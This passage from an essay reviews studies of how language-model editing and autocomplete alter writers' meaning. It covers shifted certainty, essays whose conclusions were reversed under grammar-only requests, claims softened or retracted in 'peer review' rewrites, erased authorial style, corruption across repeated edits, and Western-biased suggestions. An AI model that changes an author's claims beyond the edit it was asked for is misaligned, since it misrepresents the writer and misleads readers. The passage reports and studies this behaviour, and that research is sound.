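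These percentages include slight shifts. The 129 people who checked a sample agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, although GPT-5.4 mini matched their average view better than a typical participant did. The results are therefore better evidence of a general tendency than of an error in any particular sentence.

People distort certainty too. Journalists' versions of the same scientific findings differed in certainty from the original 23.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% when models rewrote the findings as news. This comparison is rough because the journalists may have drawn on other information.

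Larger models still changed the certainty of many findings. In the news task, the largest Claude model that Belem and colleagues tested did so for 55.7% of findings, and the smallest for 74.8%. GPT models did not improve with size. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the original certainty, the share of altered scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Upward and downward changes in certainty became about equally common, so the instructions corrected the overall bias but left many individual sentences wrong.

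### Essays that change their argument

When a model edits a whole essay, it can change the argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and an expert's feedback on each. The students had revised their essays after reading the feedback. For the study, three small models from the leading companies revised the same drafts using the same feedback.

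One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed.

The models also changed the style of the essays, making them less personal. Even when told to make minimal edits, they used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives, while the students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

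The expert's feedback asked for better evidence and reasoning as well as better grammar, but it doesn't seem to explain these changes, because the models' edits moved the essays even further from the originals without it. The way Abdulhai and colleagues measured overall change of meaning is a more serious limitation. They used software that converts each essay into a list of numbers, and such measures can respond to vocabulary as well as to claims, so examples like the reversed sentence are clearer evidence than the averages.

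Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use a model, about half relied on it heavily, and 12 refused to let it generate any of their essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without a model. The heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else.

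Access to a model was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, which would produce more neutral essays even if the model changed nobody's argument. The 86 edited essays don't have this problem, because the models edited all of them.

### Requests that invite a change

How much a model changes a text depends on how the request is worded. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When the prompt asked only for polishing, no model added more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained.

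The results were different when the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review:

| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |

A new paragraph counts as a retraction if it says the authors' claim is false, unproven or true only in a narrower form. In a related test, models reviewed a paragraph before revising it. One original paragraph said that a network had better stability properties, and the revised version said that the authors made no such claim.

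GPT-6 Astra retracted claims as often when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph as it did when given the request about peer review. An author who types "make sure this is accurate" may expect factual corrections but get a weaker conclusion.

Many of the retractions were warranted. Two doctoral students compared the full papers with rewrites GPT-6 Astra produced when the prompt asked it to address reviewers' likely concerns. Of 48 claims that both students thought the model had changed, they agreed that 28 changes were warranted and ten were unnecessary, and they disagreed or were unsure about the rest. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

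A justified correction can still misrepresent the author. If researchers believe their network is more stable, a paragraph disclaiming this does not express what they meant, even if they should have been more careful. A human colleague would probably point out the weak claim and let them decide. Authors who asked for help with peer review might accept the change once they noticed it, and the correction would then have changed their minds for the better.

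Some of the unnecessary changes did come from missing information. The models received only one paragraph of the paper. One paragraph claimed that summaries in the journal eLife simplify their subject more than other summaries do, and readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirmed it. GPT-6 Astra didn't have those scores and wrote that the claim was not established. Including the whole paper might have prevented this. By contrast, Belem and colleagues' models had the entire sentence they were supposed to preserve.

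Writers may also have a reason to accept more caution than readers want. Two AI reviewers scored the rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns higher than the polished versions, and gave lower scores once another model removed the qualifications. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's cautious versions harder to read, and rated the authors' apparent certainty at 3.4 out of 5, against 4.4 for the polished versions. Four readers are too few to generalize from, but their ratings suggest that an author can satisfy a reviewer and still give readers the wrong impression.

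### Text that no longer sounds like its author

Heavy rewriting also removes much of what distinguishes one person's writing from another's. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained programs to recognise authors from their earlier texts, then had a small model rewrite new texts by the same people for clarity and professionalism.

| Texts | Number of authors | Author recognised before rewriting | Author recognised after rewriting |
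|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |

GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model had similar effects. Most of this loss remained even when the prompt asked the model to preserve the author's voice. Correcting only grammar and spelling did far less damage. A program that recognises authors may rely on punctuation habits that colleagues wouldn't notice, so readers might still recognise the sender.

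*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that AI editing leaves a much weaker statistical trace than AI generation, and that edited text is hard to tell from human writing. But a text can look human without looking like the work of a particular person. In *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), several models polished abstracts by Chinese scientists, and all made the vocabulary more sophisticated and the sentence structure simpler.

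Writers can restore some of their style by editing a model's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people's edits moved the draft towards their own style, but the result was still closer to the model's style than to what they wrote unaided.

Whether losing the writer's style matters depends on the reader. A stranger would lose little if Ruth's email sounded like anyone else's, but Daniel, who has read her emails for ten years, might take sudden formality as a sign that she is annoyed. Changing the style can also change the claim. If a model changed "I can't make this work" to "This is not feasible", the sentence would sound more professional, but it would attribute the problem to the plan instead of to the writer.

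### Why a complete prompt is not enough

An author who pastes in a finished text has given the model all the information it needs to reproduce that text, so if the model changes "may" to "is", the reason cannot be a lack of information about the claim. The data-processing inequality limits how much of the author's meaning the output can carry, but doesn't guarantee that the output will reach that limit.

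Writers often don't say how much they want changed. "Improve this" could mean anything from correcting a comma to making a new argument. But saying how much to change helps only partly, as Belem and colleagues found for certainty and Röttger and colleagues found for political opinions.

Small error rates add up here too. If a text contains 30 of the writer's choices and a model preserves each one 98% of the time when polishing it, all 30 survive in only 55% of cases.

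Repeated editing makes this worse. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, even the best models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, so an author could check several edits, find nothing wrong and then miss the one that mattered. Many of these documents follow strict formats, in which a misplaced symbol does more harm than it would in ordinary prose.

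These results weaken the argument for long prompts in one respect, because they show that a model can change the author's meaning even when the prompt is as long as the text. They also strengthen the argument's practical conclusion, that the author might as well write the text without the model. The two causes of error have different remedies. Better models still couldn't supply a decision that Ruth never recorded, but developers could train models to make only the changes they are asked for.

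An author who starts with a complete text can also check the result much more easily. Software can mark every word that differs between the two versions, so a missing "perhaps" is easy to find. An author who typed one line has only memory to compare the draft with.

### Suggestions based on very little

Autocomplete is at the opposite extreme from editing, because the model suggests the next few words when the author has typed only a few. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a short email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

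The model's defaults were Western. It commonly suggested pizza and sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the festival. When participants wanted to name an Indian public figure, the right suggestion sometimes appeared only after they had typed more context. We would expect this if the problem is missing information, since a few more words from the writer were enough to correct the suggestion.

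The Indian participants accepted a larger share of the suggestions than the Americans did, and suggested text made up about half of their writing, compared with 42% for the Americans. They also changed at least one suggestion in more of their texts than the Americans did. Suggestions saved each group about a third of its time.

The two groups wrote more alike with suggestions. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing, although both shifts were small. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time on text written without suggestions and 83.5% on text written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%.

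The email result is the most interesting, because a request for leave contains no obvious clues such as the name of a dish. It is also the least certain, because it is based on 53 emails written without suggestions and 65 written with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of those 65. Better grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

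Agarwal and colleagues did not ask the writers whether the texts said what they meant. A writer who accepted a more American way of asking for leave may have found a phrase they like, or may have dropped a courtesy their boss expects. The experiment shows that an AI's defaults can affect wording even when the author sees every suggestion and can reject it by continuing to type.

### What writers say about different documents

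Writers' own accounts are weaker evidence than controlled experiments, because people who write publicly about AI are not typical users and nobody checks what they report. But these writers can explain why a draft was unacceptable, which researchers can't learn from logs.

Kieran Snyder's *Prompt around and find out* describes an attempt to make an 18-slide presentation with AI. Snyder, a former chief executive of the writing-software company Textio, began with a prompt of over 1,000 words and brought the total to over 3,000 in at least 15 rounds of revision. After three hours, only three slides were good enough. Snyder then made the other 15 by hand in half an hour.

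That works out at an hour for each slide the model got right and two minutes for each one made by hand. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of working by hand, because Snyder had probably worked out what the slides should say during the three hours of failed attempts. Even so, the case is close to what the argument for long prompts predicts, since describing the slides had become more work than making them.

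Snyder is happy to let models write code from long prompts, and gets better software that way on complex projects. Snyder gives two reasons for caring "way more about the shape of AI-generated text than AI-generated code": the audience reads a document directly but usually sees only what a program does, and Snyder is an excellent writer but an average programmer. The second reason suggests that the acceptable set depends on the author's skill as well as on the kind of document, since an expert notices faults that others would let pass.

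One commenter on Justis Mills's essay draws a similar line, letting Claude word technical specifications but not blog posts. The commenter also lets Claude write up research, reasoning that nobody reads a research paper for its prose. Another commenter only partly agreed, having found that Claude tends to overstate the results and needs careful watching. Belem and colleagues' measurements suggest that this caution is warranted.

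| Document | What these writers want to control | What they leave to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | The decisions | The wording |
| Research paper | The results, and for some the strength of the claims | Most of the wording |
| Program | What it does | How the code looks |
| Presentation | The content and appearance of each slide | Very little |
| Personal essay | The ideas and how to express them | Extra ways to explain an idea |

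A specification can be worded in many ways, as long as the wording preserves the author's decisions. "The server should retry" and "the server must retry" differ by one word, but a programmer may treat the first as optional. In a personal essay, the style as well as the content must be close to what the author intended.

The reader's knowledge also matters. Snyder describes having a model turn a friend's plain file of ideas into a six-page document and a two-paragraph summary. Snyder trusted that both represented the friend's view because the two friends had already discussed the ideas several times. A stranger with the same file and model could not have checked this.

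There is little survey evidence on how common such experiences are among writers. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) reports 36 responses from people who wrote marketing texts with a chatbot in several languages, including German, French, Russian, Swahili and Arabic. They took between one and 18 exchanges per text. Many specified the audience or tone and then said what to adjust, while others asked for several versions and combined the best parts. The chatbot got facts about local festivities wrong in two cases, one in Egyptian Arabic and one in Swahili. The sample is too small to show which method works best, but the writers who needed many exchanges had evidently not put everything they wanted into the first prompt.
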